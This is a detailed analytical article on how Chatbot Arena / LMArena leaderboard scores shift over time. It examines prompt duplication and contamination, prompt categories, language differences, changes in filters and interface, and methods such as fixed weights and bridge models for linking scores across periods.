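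A common argument for arenas is that developers can't prepare for questions people haven't asked yet. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* tested how far this holds, using 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from an earlier day. Fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks.

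Many of the repeats are trivial. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data, and people often gave the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. Counting repeats within a day, about 65% of prompts were unique, and removing those by the same person raised this to 80%. (One sentence in the post gives 65% as the share already seen, but the rise to 80% only makes sense the other way round.)

Other repeats are test questions that people save for new models, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". These were especially common in the week of 8 August 2024, after an update to GPT-4o, when the share of "both are bad" votes also jumped. People like such questions because most models get them wrong, and voters who see two wrong answers have good reason to press "both are bad". Trick questions could therefore explain part of the jump even if voters' standards didn't change.

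Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025, the highest monthly share. They set the similarity threshold at 0.95 and measured similarity with different software from Arena's, so their 20% is not directly comparable with Arena's 25%. A stricter threshold should find fewer duplicates in the same data. They also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

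Most prompts are new each month, but a developer who has last month's prompts has already seen some of next month's. Knowing the general style of the questions may help even more. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and tested each on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, hardly changed and if anything fell slightly. Later models have had more Arena data to learn from, so their lead over older ones may be larger on Arena's prompts than elsewhere.

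Repetition doesn't necessarily distort a ranking. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that about 9% of prompts in battles between Llama 3 70B and other top models were duplicates, and that removing them did not significantly change Llama's win rate. Arena also removes many repeats before it calculates scores.

Too few prompts are repeated to serve as a fixed test for comparing models across years. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which describes a collection of 128,287 arena votes, notes that prompts almost never recur across different pairs of models. Well-known prompts also become less useful as developers learn about them. A correct answer about "strawberry" may now show only that the model was trained on the question.

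### Hard prompts and Expert prompts

The site added its hard category in May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) presented it as a response to users' interest in more demanding questions. The classifier checks prompts against seven criteria, including domain knowledge, complexity and real-world use. The standard is fairly low, and one of Arena's own examples of a hard prompt is a question about the best temperature in a windowless office. About a third of all prompts qualify.

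In November 2025 Arena introduced a much narrower category, Expert, which covers 5.5% of prompts, selected for depth of reasoning and specificity. It separates some models that score about the same on general prompts. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On Expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440. By Arena's formula, Opus would win about 49% of battles against Grok on general prompts and 65% on Expert prompts.

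A small change in the prompt mix could therefore reverse their order. If the share of Expert prompts doubled to 11%, the overall gap would move by about 6 points in favor of Opus, enough to put it just ahead. Near the top of the leaderboard, even 6 points can move a model several places.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to the higher standards of expert users. The Expert category doesn't quite show that, because the classifier only classifies the prompt, and nobody checks the writer's qualifications. Specialists do tend to write difficult prompts, though. On Scale AI's arena, Scale Labs rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about their own field as highly difficult, and 50.7% of legal professionals'. An increase in Expert prompts may well mean that more specialists are voting, but separating the effects of their questions and their judgment would take information about both.

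### How much rankings differ by language and subject

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about differences between prompts. They used the conversations that LMArena released in 2025, with 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They calculated one ranking from all the votes and 388 more for languages, language families, subjects and combinations of these, leaving out any group with fewer than 50 votes. They then compared the spread of each ranking, the distance between its highest and lowest scores.

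Rankings by language had far wider spreads than the overall ranking, in some cases about a hundred times as wide. Rankings by subject alone, by hour or for random groups of votes had spreads similar to the overall ranking's. Moondra and colleagues conclude that people who write in the same language largely agree about models, and that the overall ranking combines groups that disagree.

Small groups could produce the same pattern without any real agreement. Fifty votes on 52 models come to about two battles per model, so the scores can be extreme, as they probably were in the personal rankings of Gârbacea and colleagues. Random groups are a good check only if they are as small as the language groups. Moondra and colleagues also judged each ranking by how well it matched the votes used to calculate it. A ranking built from 50 votes can match those votes almost perfectly and still be useless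 for predicting new ones.

Some of the paper's other figures are less alarming than they look. It reports that 72% of decisive votes (nearly two-thirds, according to the abstract) are cancelled by opposite votes on the same pair of models. But if A beats B 64 times in 100, 72 of those votes cancel, and A is still clearly the favorite. The paper also equates a 50-point lead with a 53% chance of winning, whereas Arena's formula gives 57%. Grok 4 ranked third overall and last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa, but it was released on 9 July 2025 and the data end on 25 July, so very few people can have judged it in those languages.

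Li and colleagues used more than two million prompts and found milder differences. The rankings for different subjects and languages were fairly similar, although the Korean ranking differed somewhat from the rest. Rankings for coding, mathematics and hard prompts were more like one another than like the creative writing ranking. Even so, OpenAI's o1-mini did well on mathematics and poorly on creative writing, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was strong on creative writing and weak on code.

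Both language and subject are therefore worth correcting for, preferably with a few large groups instead of hundreds of tiny ones. There is less evidence about change over time. Moondra and colleagues had only about three months of votes, and their hourly rankings looked like random ones, so their results can't show whether rankings for a given kind of prompt differ from year to year.

### Recombining scores with fixed weights

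The correction works like the reweighting of voters, but it reweights groups of prompts instead. Arena's categories overlap. A request for a Python function with five exact requirements, for example, could count as coding, hard and instruction following at once. This is why the seven shares that LMArena published for the summer of 2025 add up to 134%. A researcher therefore first has to assign each prompt to a single group, for instance by checking for code, then mathematics, then creative writing, and labeling the rest "other". The same classifier should label the prompts from both years.

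The next step is to calculate Bradley–Terry scores within each group and year, using the same models throughout, and to turn the gap between two models into an expected share of wins. The shares are then averaged with weights that stay the same in both years:

fixed-weight share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is one model's share of wins in a group, w is the weight of that group, and the weights add up to 1. An invented example with two models, X and Y, shows what this can change:

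| Group | Prompts, year 1 | Prompts, year 2 | X's wins, year 1 | X's wins, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, coding | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| English, other | 60% | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| Other languages | 20% | 50% | 55% | 55% |

With each year's actual prompts, X's share of wins rises from 50% to 51.5%, a gain of about 10 Arena points, even though X did worse in one group and no better in any other. With year 1's weights in both years, its share falls from 50% to 47%, a loss of about 21 points. With year 2's weights in both years, it falls from 53% to 51.5%. Both sets of weights show a fall, but of different sizes, so it's worth reporting both results.

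Results for small groups are unreliable. Fifty votes on a single pair leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it is better to merge small languages than to score each one separately. A group may also lack the battles needed to connect its models. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing, where model A had beaten model B and model C had beaten model D. The software ranked all four, even though neither A nor B had faced C or D.

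A single score pooled over several years doesn't solve the problem, because models leave the site while the prompts keep changing. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. When one model left at that point, with results mostly from the first kind of task, the final ranking of the four differed from the ranking when it stayed.

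Fixed weights also can't make up for questions that voters rarely ask. Singh and colleagues report that the 33,000 conversations from 2023 included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. No choice of weights would make those votes a good test of medieval literature.

The kind of work users request within a category is the hardest thing to hold constant across years. In 2023 someone who wanted help with code might have asked for a short function, since models could do little more. In 2026 the same person may paste in errors from a large project and expect a working repair. Both prompts count as English coding, but a model that handles the first may fail at the second. Arena has also opened separate sections for web development and for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some of the most demanding coding work may now go there instead of into the text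 ranking.

Dividing the groups further by prompt length and number of turns would help a little. Where the text is available, a researcher can also match each recent prompt with the most similar one from 2023 and compare results on the matched prompts only. A request that nobody would have tried in 2023 has no match, so this comparison covers only the kinds of work people brought to the site in both years.

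## Dating the changes in rules, filters and interface

Even with the same voters and the same prompts, two rankings can differ because the site changed its rules. A rule can affect which votes people cast, which of those votes count, or how the counted votes become scores. Changes to the interface are the hardest to correct for, because someone who has the votes can rerun a filter or a calculation but can't find out how the voters of 2023 would have used a feature they didn't have.

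### Where the dates come from

The first place to look is the Leaderboard Changelog, where the site has logged all changes to its ranking methods, but only since July 2025, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Most entries just announce new models, so the few that record rule changes are easy to miss.

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) is a separate list of changes to the site itself. Both lists are worth checking because a feature can launch before its votes count. For example, image battles in Arena's agent mode went live on 21 October 2026, and Arena announced five days later that they counted towards the image rankings.

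The site's code is the best record of changes in the early years. LMSYS (2024) had a policy of publishing all of it, including the code for the pages, the ranking method and the detection of anomalous voters. A public code archive stores each change as a commit, with a date, a short message and the altered lines. Chen and colleagues examined the history of the file for the anonymous battle page and found 56 commits between May 2023 and August 2024, eleven of which changed at least 50 lines.

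The number of lines changed is a poor guide to importance. The largest of the eleven changes altered 346 lines on 15 April 2024, with the message "Code update", so a researcher has to read the code to learn what it did. A new button takes far less code and can matter more. The site added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, five days after it opened, so the earliest voters couldn't reject both answers. Chen and colleagues therefore left out the roughly 4,100 battles from before May.

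Commit dates can also be wrong by weeks. A commit message from 24 December 2023 mentions adding models from Perplexity, an AI search company, but those models appear in the vote log from November. The public code seems to have been updated more than three weeks after the live site. When sources disagree, it's safer to record a range of dates and leave out the votes cast within it.

The commits that Chen and colleagues examined end in August 2024, eleven months before the changelog begins. Blog posts fill part of this gap, and one announced a new interface in May 2025. Dating changes from commits may not work for the current site, because Arena's 2026 policy mentions open code only for evaluation and ranking, not for the pages that voters see.

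### The main changes

This table covers changes to the text ranking.

| Date | Change | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | "Both are bad" button | Votes cast |
| December 2023 | Bradley–Terry replaces Elo | Calculation |
| 27 May 2025 | New interface, with repeated votes in one conversation | Votes cast |
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger removal of duplicates (about 10% of votes) and of prompts that expose a model's identity (under 4%) | Votes counted |
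| 23 July 2025 | Reweighting of battles | Calculation |
| 8 September 2025 | Removal of misdirected image requests | Votes counted |
| 17 September 2025 | Filter on anomalous voters | Votes counted |
| 18 September 2025 | "Preliminary" tag | Label only |
| 4 October 2025 | Removal of battles between a model and itself | Votes counted |
| 16 October 2025 | Narrower coding category, also for old votes | Category ranking |
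| 13 January 2026 | More consistent use of filters | Votes counted |
| March 2026 | Some direct chats become battles | Votes cast |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from those battles count, with two bias corrections | Votes counted, calculation |

A full list would also include the switch to style-controlled scores, the retirement of models and changes of prompt classifier. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies changelog entries, lists no further changes to the rules for text votes between 4 November and 3 December 2026.

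### What the filters and weights do

The duplicate filter counts how often each exact prompt occurs. For the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, it keeps a limited number of votes and discards the rest. Arena describes the July 2025 version as a stronger form of an existing process, so earlier rankings already left out some duplicates.

Chen and colleagues applied such a filter to frozen pairs in the older vote log, removing 115,020 votes on frequently repeated prompts, or 9% of the total. This raised the "both are bad" share from 17.1% to 17.7%, because voters had rejected both answers in only 11.1% of the removed battles. A comparison between an unfiltered year and a filtered one could therefore show a rise of about half a point even if the voters had not changed. The filter affected the trend much less, with the share growing by 1.71 points a month when the removed votes were included and 1.68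 when they were not.

Arena uses an identity filter to keep the test blind. A language model detects prompts meant to reveal which model is answering, such as "What is your name?", and Arena drops the conversations that contain them, along with associated conversations.

The September 2025 filter removes people whose voting patterns suggest they choose arbitrarily. Arena doesn't give the number of votes it removes, but the filter should widen the gaps between scores, because random votes pull scores together. Suppose model X leads model Y by 100 points among careful voters, which means it wins 64% of the time. If 5% of all votes are random, X wins 63.3% of the time and its lead shrinks to 95 points. Removing the random votes restores the 100-point lead, which could look as if X had improved.

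Reweighting can change scores without removing any votes. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of 900 battles and Z in 50% of 100 battles, while battles with other models have fixed Y and Z at equal scores. If every battle counts equally, X wins 59% of the time and leads both by 63 points. If the two pairs count equally instead, X wins 55% and leads by 35 points. The weights would make no difference if the Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly, since X would then beat Y and Z equally often. Arena warned that reweighting would widen the margins of error and create more ties, so a wider margin after July 2025 doesn't mean that voters had started to disagree more.

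The "preliminary" tag marks a model that people tested under a code name before its release. The tag stays until enough votes have come in after the release, and it doesn't change votes or scores. The votes behind a preliminary score can predate the release, which matters when assigning scores to periods.

Arena reported that the January 2026 update caused only minimal changes in rank, with larger score changes for models with few votes. But if the update made the filters more consistent, they had presumably missed some votes before. Applying the announced rules of autumn 2025 to the same votes may therefore not exactly reproduce the ranking that Arena published at the time.

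Some changes affect only one model. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in the code, vision, document and search rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. The change did not include the text score, so the model's text and vision scores now cover different periods.

### Voting again in the same conversation

The new interface introduced in May 2025 changed the kind of comparison that voters make. LMArena explains that people can keep asking questions after a vote. The site reveals the names of the first two models, draws two new ones, and gives both new models the winning answer as part of the conversation.

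If a visitor asks for a warmer cover letter, prefers model A's version, and then asks for a shorter one, two new models both edit A's letter. The second vote therefore partly tests how well each model works with another model's writing. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side of the screen. The two models then start from different letters, and one letter may be much worse than the other.

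About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation, but one conversation contained 118 votes. Votes from such a long conversation are hardly independent, since they probably come from one person discussing one subject.

LMArena compared scores from first votes with scores from all votes, and every Gemini model scored lower when later votes were included. The scores of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B also fell noticeably, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. If a hypothetical model won 55% of first votes and 45% of later ones, a mix of 70% first votes and 30% later votes would give it a 52% win rate, and its lead over its opponents would fall from 35 rating points to 14.

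LMArena traced part of the Gemini decline to the earlier answers. When the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less ground between the first vote and the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost even less. The same test gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. LMArena interpreted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain as a sign that it does well in long conversations. That may be right, but people who continue after the first vote may also have different tasks and tastes from those who leave.

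Using only first votes gives the best comparison with earlier years. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released from April to July 2025 make this easy, because each record includes the vote's place in its conversation. The match with the old interface still isn't perfect. Someone who knows they can continue after voting may vote sooner, so even first votes could follow shorter conversations than before.

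The launch date also doesn't cleanly separate votes cast on the old interface from votes cast on the new one. LMArena had collected over 40,000 votes during the beta test, and it kept the old site running at a separate address after the launch, so for a while people could vote through either interface. Comparing votes from the two sites in the same weeks could help separate the effect of the interface from other changes over time, though people who stayed with the old site may have differed from those who moved.

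### Votes from direct chats

In one experiment, Arena turns some direct chats, its ordinary chats with one model, into battles partway through. Two randomly drawn models answer, and the user votes and then returns to the chat. According to the changelog, the experiment began in March 2026, but it may have started earlier, because Arena (2026) described it on a help page updated on 27 February, with a screenshot dated 22 January. In its FAQ, Arena still says that direct mode has no voting.

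Battles from direct chats bring longer and harder prompts. They also add only decisive votes, which can considerably lower the overall share of "both are bad" votes. For example, if voters reject both answers in 20% of ordinary battles and direct chats supply 30% of all counted votes, the overall share is 14%. A researcher studying this share should calculate it from ordinary battles alone.

Leaving out undecided voters can also widen the gaps between scores. With 50 wins for A, 30 for B and 20 ties, A leads by about 70 points if each tie counts as half a win. If those 20 people had skipped the vote instead, the result would be 50 to 30, and A would lead by 89 points.

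Arena found two biases in the new votes. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. To correct for this, Arena added two terms to the Bradley–Terry model. Arena uses the same general method for other extensions: the chance of a win depends on a weighted sum of several factors, and the software estimates the weights together with the models' strengths. The changelog names the two new terms without printing the full equation. On the usual scale, the natural way to write it is

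total = gap + L × d + C × (a − b)

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−total/400))

As before, the gap is A's score minus B's, where A is the model on the left. L is the left side's advantage in Arena points, and d is 1 for a battle from a direct chat and 0 for any other. C is the advantage of coming from the same company as the earlier answers. In a direct-chat battle, a is 1 if A comes from that company, and b is 1 if B does. Otherwise each is 0. If both models come from that company, a and b cancel out. Style terms are added in the same way.

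Suppose the software estimates L at 20 points and C at 30. If A is on the left and comes from the same company as the earlier answers, it gets 50 extra points and should win 57% of its battles against an equally strong B. If A wins exactly 57% of them, it gets no lead over B in the ranking.

The company term probably matters more for the ranking. If the site assigns sides at random, each model appears on the left about half the time, so the left-side advantage largely averages out. The company advantage does not, because models from a company that people often choose for direct chat will continue their own conversations more often. Without the correction, the company's popularity would raise its scores.

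The correction, as Arena describes it, uses one company weight for all models. LMArena's 2025 results suggest that this is too simple, since Gemini models benefited from earlier Gemini answers while OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern. A single average weight could correct too little for some companies and too much for others. The advantage also may not be entirely a bias. If someone has spent an hour with one model and wants the same tone to continue, a model that keeps it has done the job better. The corrected score compares models without that advantage, so it is useful for a general ranking but less useful for predicting what that user would choose.

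### Published and recomputed rankings

A published ranking shows the scores that Arena displayed on a given date, calculated from the votes and rules it had then. A recomputed ranking applies different rules, usually newer ones, to the same votes.

Historical questions require the published version. If a company advertised first place in August 2025, readers can check the claim only against the leaderboard published on the day of the claim. Arena keeps an archive of published leaderboards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each ranking there has a "latest" file and a "full" file with all its historical data.

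Scores are safer to compare than ranks, even in this archive. At one point Arena changed the rank column to follow the order of the scores and moved ties into a separate rank spread. Scores and margins of error stayed the same, but a model that had shared first place could drop to third.

A recomputed ranking is better for checking whether voters' preferences changed, because both periods can follow the same rules. The calculation should include only votes cast by the earlier date, because later votes don't show what people preferred at the time, though they may give a better estimate of how strong a model was.

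With both versions, a change can be divided into two parts. Suppose X led Y by 40 points in a ranking published in June 2025 and by 25 in one published in February 2026. If the June votes give a lead of 30 points under the February rules, then the new rules explain 10 points of the fall and the additional votes explain 5. Applying the June rules to the February votes may divide the change slightly differently, in which case both results are worth reporting.

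Gaps in the public data limit this method. Arena has released its ranking code but only a fraction of its votes, so a recomputed ranking usually has wider margins of error than the published one. The old log also lacks the text of the prompts, so nobody can apply the 2025 identity filter to its 2023 votes.

### Checking for a break

The simplest way to check the effect of a change in filters or calculation is to compare the last leaderboard published before it with the first one published after. The two share nearly all their votes, so if a long-established model's score moves by 10 points between them, the change in rules is the likely reason.

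A change in the interface affects only new votes, so the check has to compare votes from before and after the change, ideally on frozen pairs. It must also allow for any existing trend. If the "both are bad" share rises steadily by 1.7 points a month, its average for the three weeks after any date will be about 1.2 points higher than for the three weeks before, even if nothing special happened that day.

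Chen and colleagues fitted a separate trend on each side of a change and measured the jump between them. They used up to 21 days on each side and compared each frozen pair only with itself. Across the eleven major commits, the jumps in the "both are bad" share averaged 1.6 percentage points, ignoring direction. The average was the same at 36 arbitrary dates well away from the major commits.

The arbitrary dates also show that a normal fluctuation can easily be mistaken for a break. About 5% of them should have had a statistically significant jump by chance, but 14% did, compared with two of the eleven major commits (18%). To count as a break, a jump therefore needs to be unusual compared with those at arbitrary dates, as well as statistically significant.

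The share fell significantly twice, each time close to the arrival of an important model. The first fall was at the commit of 15 April 2024, six days after GPT-4 Turbo's April version joined the site. The second was on 10 May, three days before GPT-4o arrived and the share jumped by about 5 points. A 21-day window can't reliably separate the effects of events this close together. The public code also lagged behind the live site, so a real jump could have come several weeks before the commit. The results are good evidence against large breaks on the commit dates themselves, but weaker evidence that the interface had no effect.

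After testing the individual dates, a researcher can recompute both periods under one set of rules that works for both. Comparing 2024 with summer 2025 would mean using only first votes from anonymous battles, and limiting repeated prompts and handling ties the same way in both periods. If one period has no prompt text, the researcher has to leave out filters that need it for both. For data from after March 2026, the researcher should also exclude battles from direct chats, because the earlier periods have no equivalent.

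Repeating the calculation with a few reasonable variations, such as a stricter limit on repeated prompts or no reweighting, helps show whether these choices explain a change in ranking. If X leads Y by 20 to 25 points in 2024 and trails by 5 to 10 in 2025 under every version, the rules that were varied are unlikely to explain the reversal. If X's lead disappears only when the calculation includes later votes in a conversation, the new interface is a better explanation than a general change in taste.

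## Linking scores from different periods

The March version of GPT-4 outscored the June version by 49 points in December 2023, although visitors had mostly judged the two in different months. The gap appeared when LMSYS separated the two versions' votes, which it had previously counted together.

One of LMSYS's three possible explanations was that the voters or their prompts had changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo offers a partial check because it also had March and June versions, and its June version scored 6 points higher. A broad change in voters or prompts would probably have lowered the scores of both models' June versions, so this is some evidence against that explanation. A narrower change could still have affected only GPT-4.

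Later leaderboards show how the gap changed after LMSYS brought the March version back and new votes came in. A screenshot in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which introduced the Mixtral model, shows the scores on 22 December. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* has a table from just after Claude 3 Opus reached first place. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) says this happened in late March 2024.

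| Leaderboard | March version | June version | Gap | Expected wins for the March version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS update, December 2023 | 1201 | 1152 | 49 | 57% |
| 22 December 2023 | 1192 | 1158 | 34 | 55% |
| Late March 2024 | 1185 | 1158 | 27 | 54% |

By late March 2024 the older version had 33,499 votes. It probably had only about 5,000 when the site retired it, because by July 2023 the whole site had collected about 53,000 votes on about 20 models. Most of its votes therefore came from months when both versions were online, and with these votes included, the gap shrank by almost half. Chance may explain part of the change, as the original gap had a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Most likely, people did prefer the older version, but comparing votes from different months had exaggerated the preference.

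The later scores may still understate how often the older version won when the two met. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that results between versions of one model are more lopsided than their scores predict. In the log of 1.8 million battles, the gap implied by two versions' direct battles was 1.19 times the gap in their scores when ties counted as half wins, and 1.37 times when ties were left out. The 27-point gap would then become 32 or 37 points. One possible reason is that versions of one model differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently, while a choice between very different answers depends more on personal taste.

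This is a good reason to have voters compare two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes typically put the estimated win rate within 3 percentage points of the true one. Error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so 1,000 votes would reduce it to about 1.5 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were collected.

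### Building a bridge between two periods

Bringing an old model back is the best solution, but usually only the site's operator can do it. Anyone else has to link the periods through bridge models, which are models that people judged in both. The first step is to calculate scores separately for each period. The next is to see how far each bridge model's score differs between the two calculations, and the last is to shift all the newer scores by the average difference:

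linked score = new score + average of (old score − new score) over the bridge models

In this invented example, the two calculations use different zeros, and models X and Y never met:

| Model | 2023 score | 2025 score | 2025 score on the 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, retired in 2024 | 1100 | – | – |
| B, bridge | 1000 | 200 | 1000 |
| C, bridge | 1050 | 250 | 1050 |
| Y, new in 2025 | – | 450 | 1250 |

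Each bridge model's score differs by 800 points between the two periods, so Y's linked score is 1250, which is 150 points above X's. X and Y never met in a battle, but the formula gives Y a 70% chance of beating X.

The leaderboards of December 2023 and March 2024 offer some practice with real numbers. The November version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 1243 to 1251 between them, the March version of GPT-4 fell by 7 points, the June version stayed the same, and Claude 1 fell from 1149 to 1146. On average the four fell by half a point, so the two scales need almost no correction. (The agreement is partly automatic, since the later leaderboard includes the earlier votes.)

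A fifth name, Gemini Pro, appears on both lists, with scores of 1111 and 1203. Including it would turn the average change into a rise of 18 points. But the two entries are almost certainly different systems, because the vote log that Chen and colleagues used contains both a plain Gemini Pro and a January 2024 version from Google's chatbot Bard.

Arena pools all the votes and estimates one strength per model, so models that stayed online for a while link the scores from different periods without a separate step. This works if each model's strength relative to the others is constant. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that Arena's current code still makes this assumption. However, voters' tastes and prompts change over time, so a model's relative strength can change even if the model itself is frozen.

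Anchoring scores to one model doesn't correct for changes in voters. LMArena said in 2025 that holding Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 fixes the scale across periods and makes scores comparable. The anchor does give every leaderboard a common reference point, which earlier ones lacked (Mixtral scored 1121 on 22 December 2023). But if voters came to like Mixtral 30 points less relative to every other model, its score would stay at 1114 and all the others would rise by 30. A reader might mistake that rise for a year of progress when only voters' taste for Mixtral had changed.

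### When the bridge itself moves

The same thing can happen with any bridge model. Suppose B and C both write in a chatty tone that voters liked in 2023 but are tired of by 2025, so each loses 60 points against both X and Y. Y's lead over B grows from 250 points to 310. The link now puts Y at 1310, 210 points above X, which implies that Y would win 77% of their battles. Voters in either year would have given Y only 70%, and the extra 60 points come entirely from voters' changed opinion of B and C.

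If only B had lost favor, linking through B would give Y a score of 1310 and linking through C would give 1250, and the disagreement would be a warning. If all the bridge models gain or lose favor equally, they give the same wrong score, and there is no warning. Choosing bridge models from several companies and with different strengths reduces this risk, since similar models are more likely to gain or lose favor together. Repeating the calculation with each bridge model left out in turn shows how much the result depends on any one of them.

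If voters become less consistent, the gaps between models' scores shrink, and adding a constant can't correct that. The linked score is then *a* × new score + *b*, where *a* is chosen so that the bridge models' linked scores are as spread out as their scores in the old period.

There is some evidence that this happened in 2023. Chen and colleagues followed frozen pairs whose scores differed by at least 20 points and measured how often the stronger model won the decisive votes. Within the same pairs, this share fell by as much as 9.4 percentage points in the first months after May 2023, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below its starting level. A fall from 67% to 62% would shrink a score gap of 123 points to 85. The early months had few votes and few models, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a link between early 2023 and later periods probably needs the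 second number.

The 2024 results are much better for linking. The stronger model's share showed no trend from January to mid-August, and the margin of error allows a change of at most about 2 percentage points over the whole period. However, this test averages over many pairs, so the result could be flat even if some models gained favor while others lost it. Anyone who relies on a particular bridge model should check that model's own pairs.

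If each model's strength is treated as approximately constant, the pooled scores can be used to measure how much models improved between periods. Chen and colleagues calculated one rating per model from the whole log and found that the average rating of models in battles rose by about 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. They estimate that a model drawn from the later battles would score about 78% against one drawn from the earlier ones. In August 2024, four in five model appearances were by models rated above every model online in May 2023.

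### What exam boards and chess federations do

Exam boards solve a similar problem every year through a process called equating. This year's exam may be easier than last year's, so a higher average doesn't prove that students have improved. Boards often put some of the same questions in both exams. If this year's students do no better than last year's on the shared questions but much better on the rest, the new questions were probably easier, and the board adjusts the scores.

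On Arena, the voters and their prompts are like an exam paper, and the models are like the students. Bridge models are like students who sit both papers. This method is awkward in schools because students learn or forget between sittings. Frozen models do neither, so in this respect the method works better on Arena.

Exam boards have a larger advantage in that they write both papers to the same plan, whereas nobody plans Arena's prompts. Boards also watch for shared questions that have become easier or harder relative to the others, perhaps because a topic has entered the syllabus or a question has leaked. They can remove these questions from the link. The equivalent on Arena is to drop a bridge model whose position relative to the other bridge models has clearly changed.

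The best chess players today have higher ratings than the best players of fifty years ago, and people have long disagreed about whether they play better or whether a given rating now reflects weaker play, which is known as rating inflation. In the basic system, the winner gains the points the loser gives up, so the total changes only when players join or leave. If someone joins, loses 100 points and quits, the other players keep those points, which pushes ratings up. A talented beginner who joins with a low rating and improves takes points from established players, which pushes their ratings down even if they play as well as ever.

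Arena's current scores don't gain or lose points in this way, because the software recalculates them from all the votes. Even the site's early Elo ratings differed from chess ratings. In chess, a setting called K controls how much each new game counts, and the US federation lowers it for experienced players. LMSYS found the ratings too unstable with this method, so it shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and used the results from all of them. Unlike a chess rating, an Arena Elo rating from mid-2023 therefore doesn't give more weight to the most recent votes.

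A modern chess program can grade the moves in games from any decade without using ratings, which gives chess an independent way to compare players from different periods. Arena has no comparable check for a task like writing a cover letter, where the voters' preference is the only standard. Singh and colleagues also point out that the rules of chess stay fixed while the tasks on Arena keep changing.

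### Retired models and broken chains

A bridge works only while its models remain online, and most don't stay long. Of the 2,231 frozen pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, only 14 had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Linking 2023 to 2026 therefore takes a chain of shorter links, each of which adds some error. If nine links are each off by 5 points, the total error is typically about 15 points when the directions are random, and 45 when they are all the same.

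Singh and colleagues found that by spring 2025 the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models without announcing it. This affected 80% of proprietary models and close to 90% of open ones, but the site's public code listed only 47 models as retired. They argue that this distorts the ranking when prompts change, because a retired model's record comes from the old prompts.

Their simulation of four models, A to D, on two kinds of task shows how retiring a model can shift the results when the mix of prompts changes. It has 1,000 battles before the change and 1,000 after. B beats D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. If we assume, for illustration, that the first task makes up 80% of the first period, B wins 76% of its battles against D there. With the proportions reversed in the second period, B would win only 34%. When D retires after the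 first period, B's record against D includes only battles from the period that favored B. In the simulation, A and D ended up lower, and B and C higher, than if D had stayed.

The ranking without retirement, which Singh and colleagues call the true one, is better described as the ranking for an even mix of both periods, since someone who wants to know which model is best on today's prompts should ignore the first period. The simulation also uses extreme win rates. For most pairs of real models, the win rate varies across subjects by much less than 70 percentage points, so the effect on Arena is probably smaller, but nobody can measure it for a model that no longer receives votes.

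Bradley–Terry scores exist only if, however the models are divided into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues tested what happens when some models never meet, even indirectly. They gave seven models fixed strengths and ran 2,000 battles. The calculated ranking matched the true one when every model could meet every other, but four of the seven models were misplaced when the allowed pairings were restricted so that the network was sparse or split.

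Arena's models are unlikely to have split into two groups with no votes linking them, because new models normally overlap with older ones for months. A more realistic problem is that too few votes link the older and newer models. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tests the effect of deleting one well-connected model, with about 6% of the votes, from a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Twenty-eight other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Most of the moves were small, since only about 1.5% of all pairs changed order. The test is also harsher than retirement, because Arena keeps a retired model's old votes. Still, it shows how much other models' scores can depend on a single model that links them.

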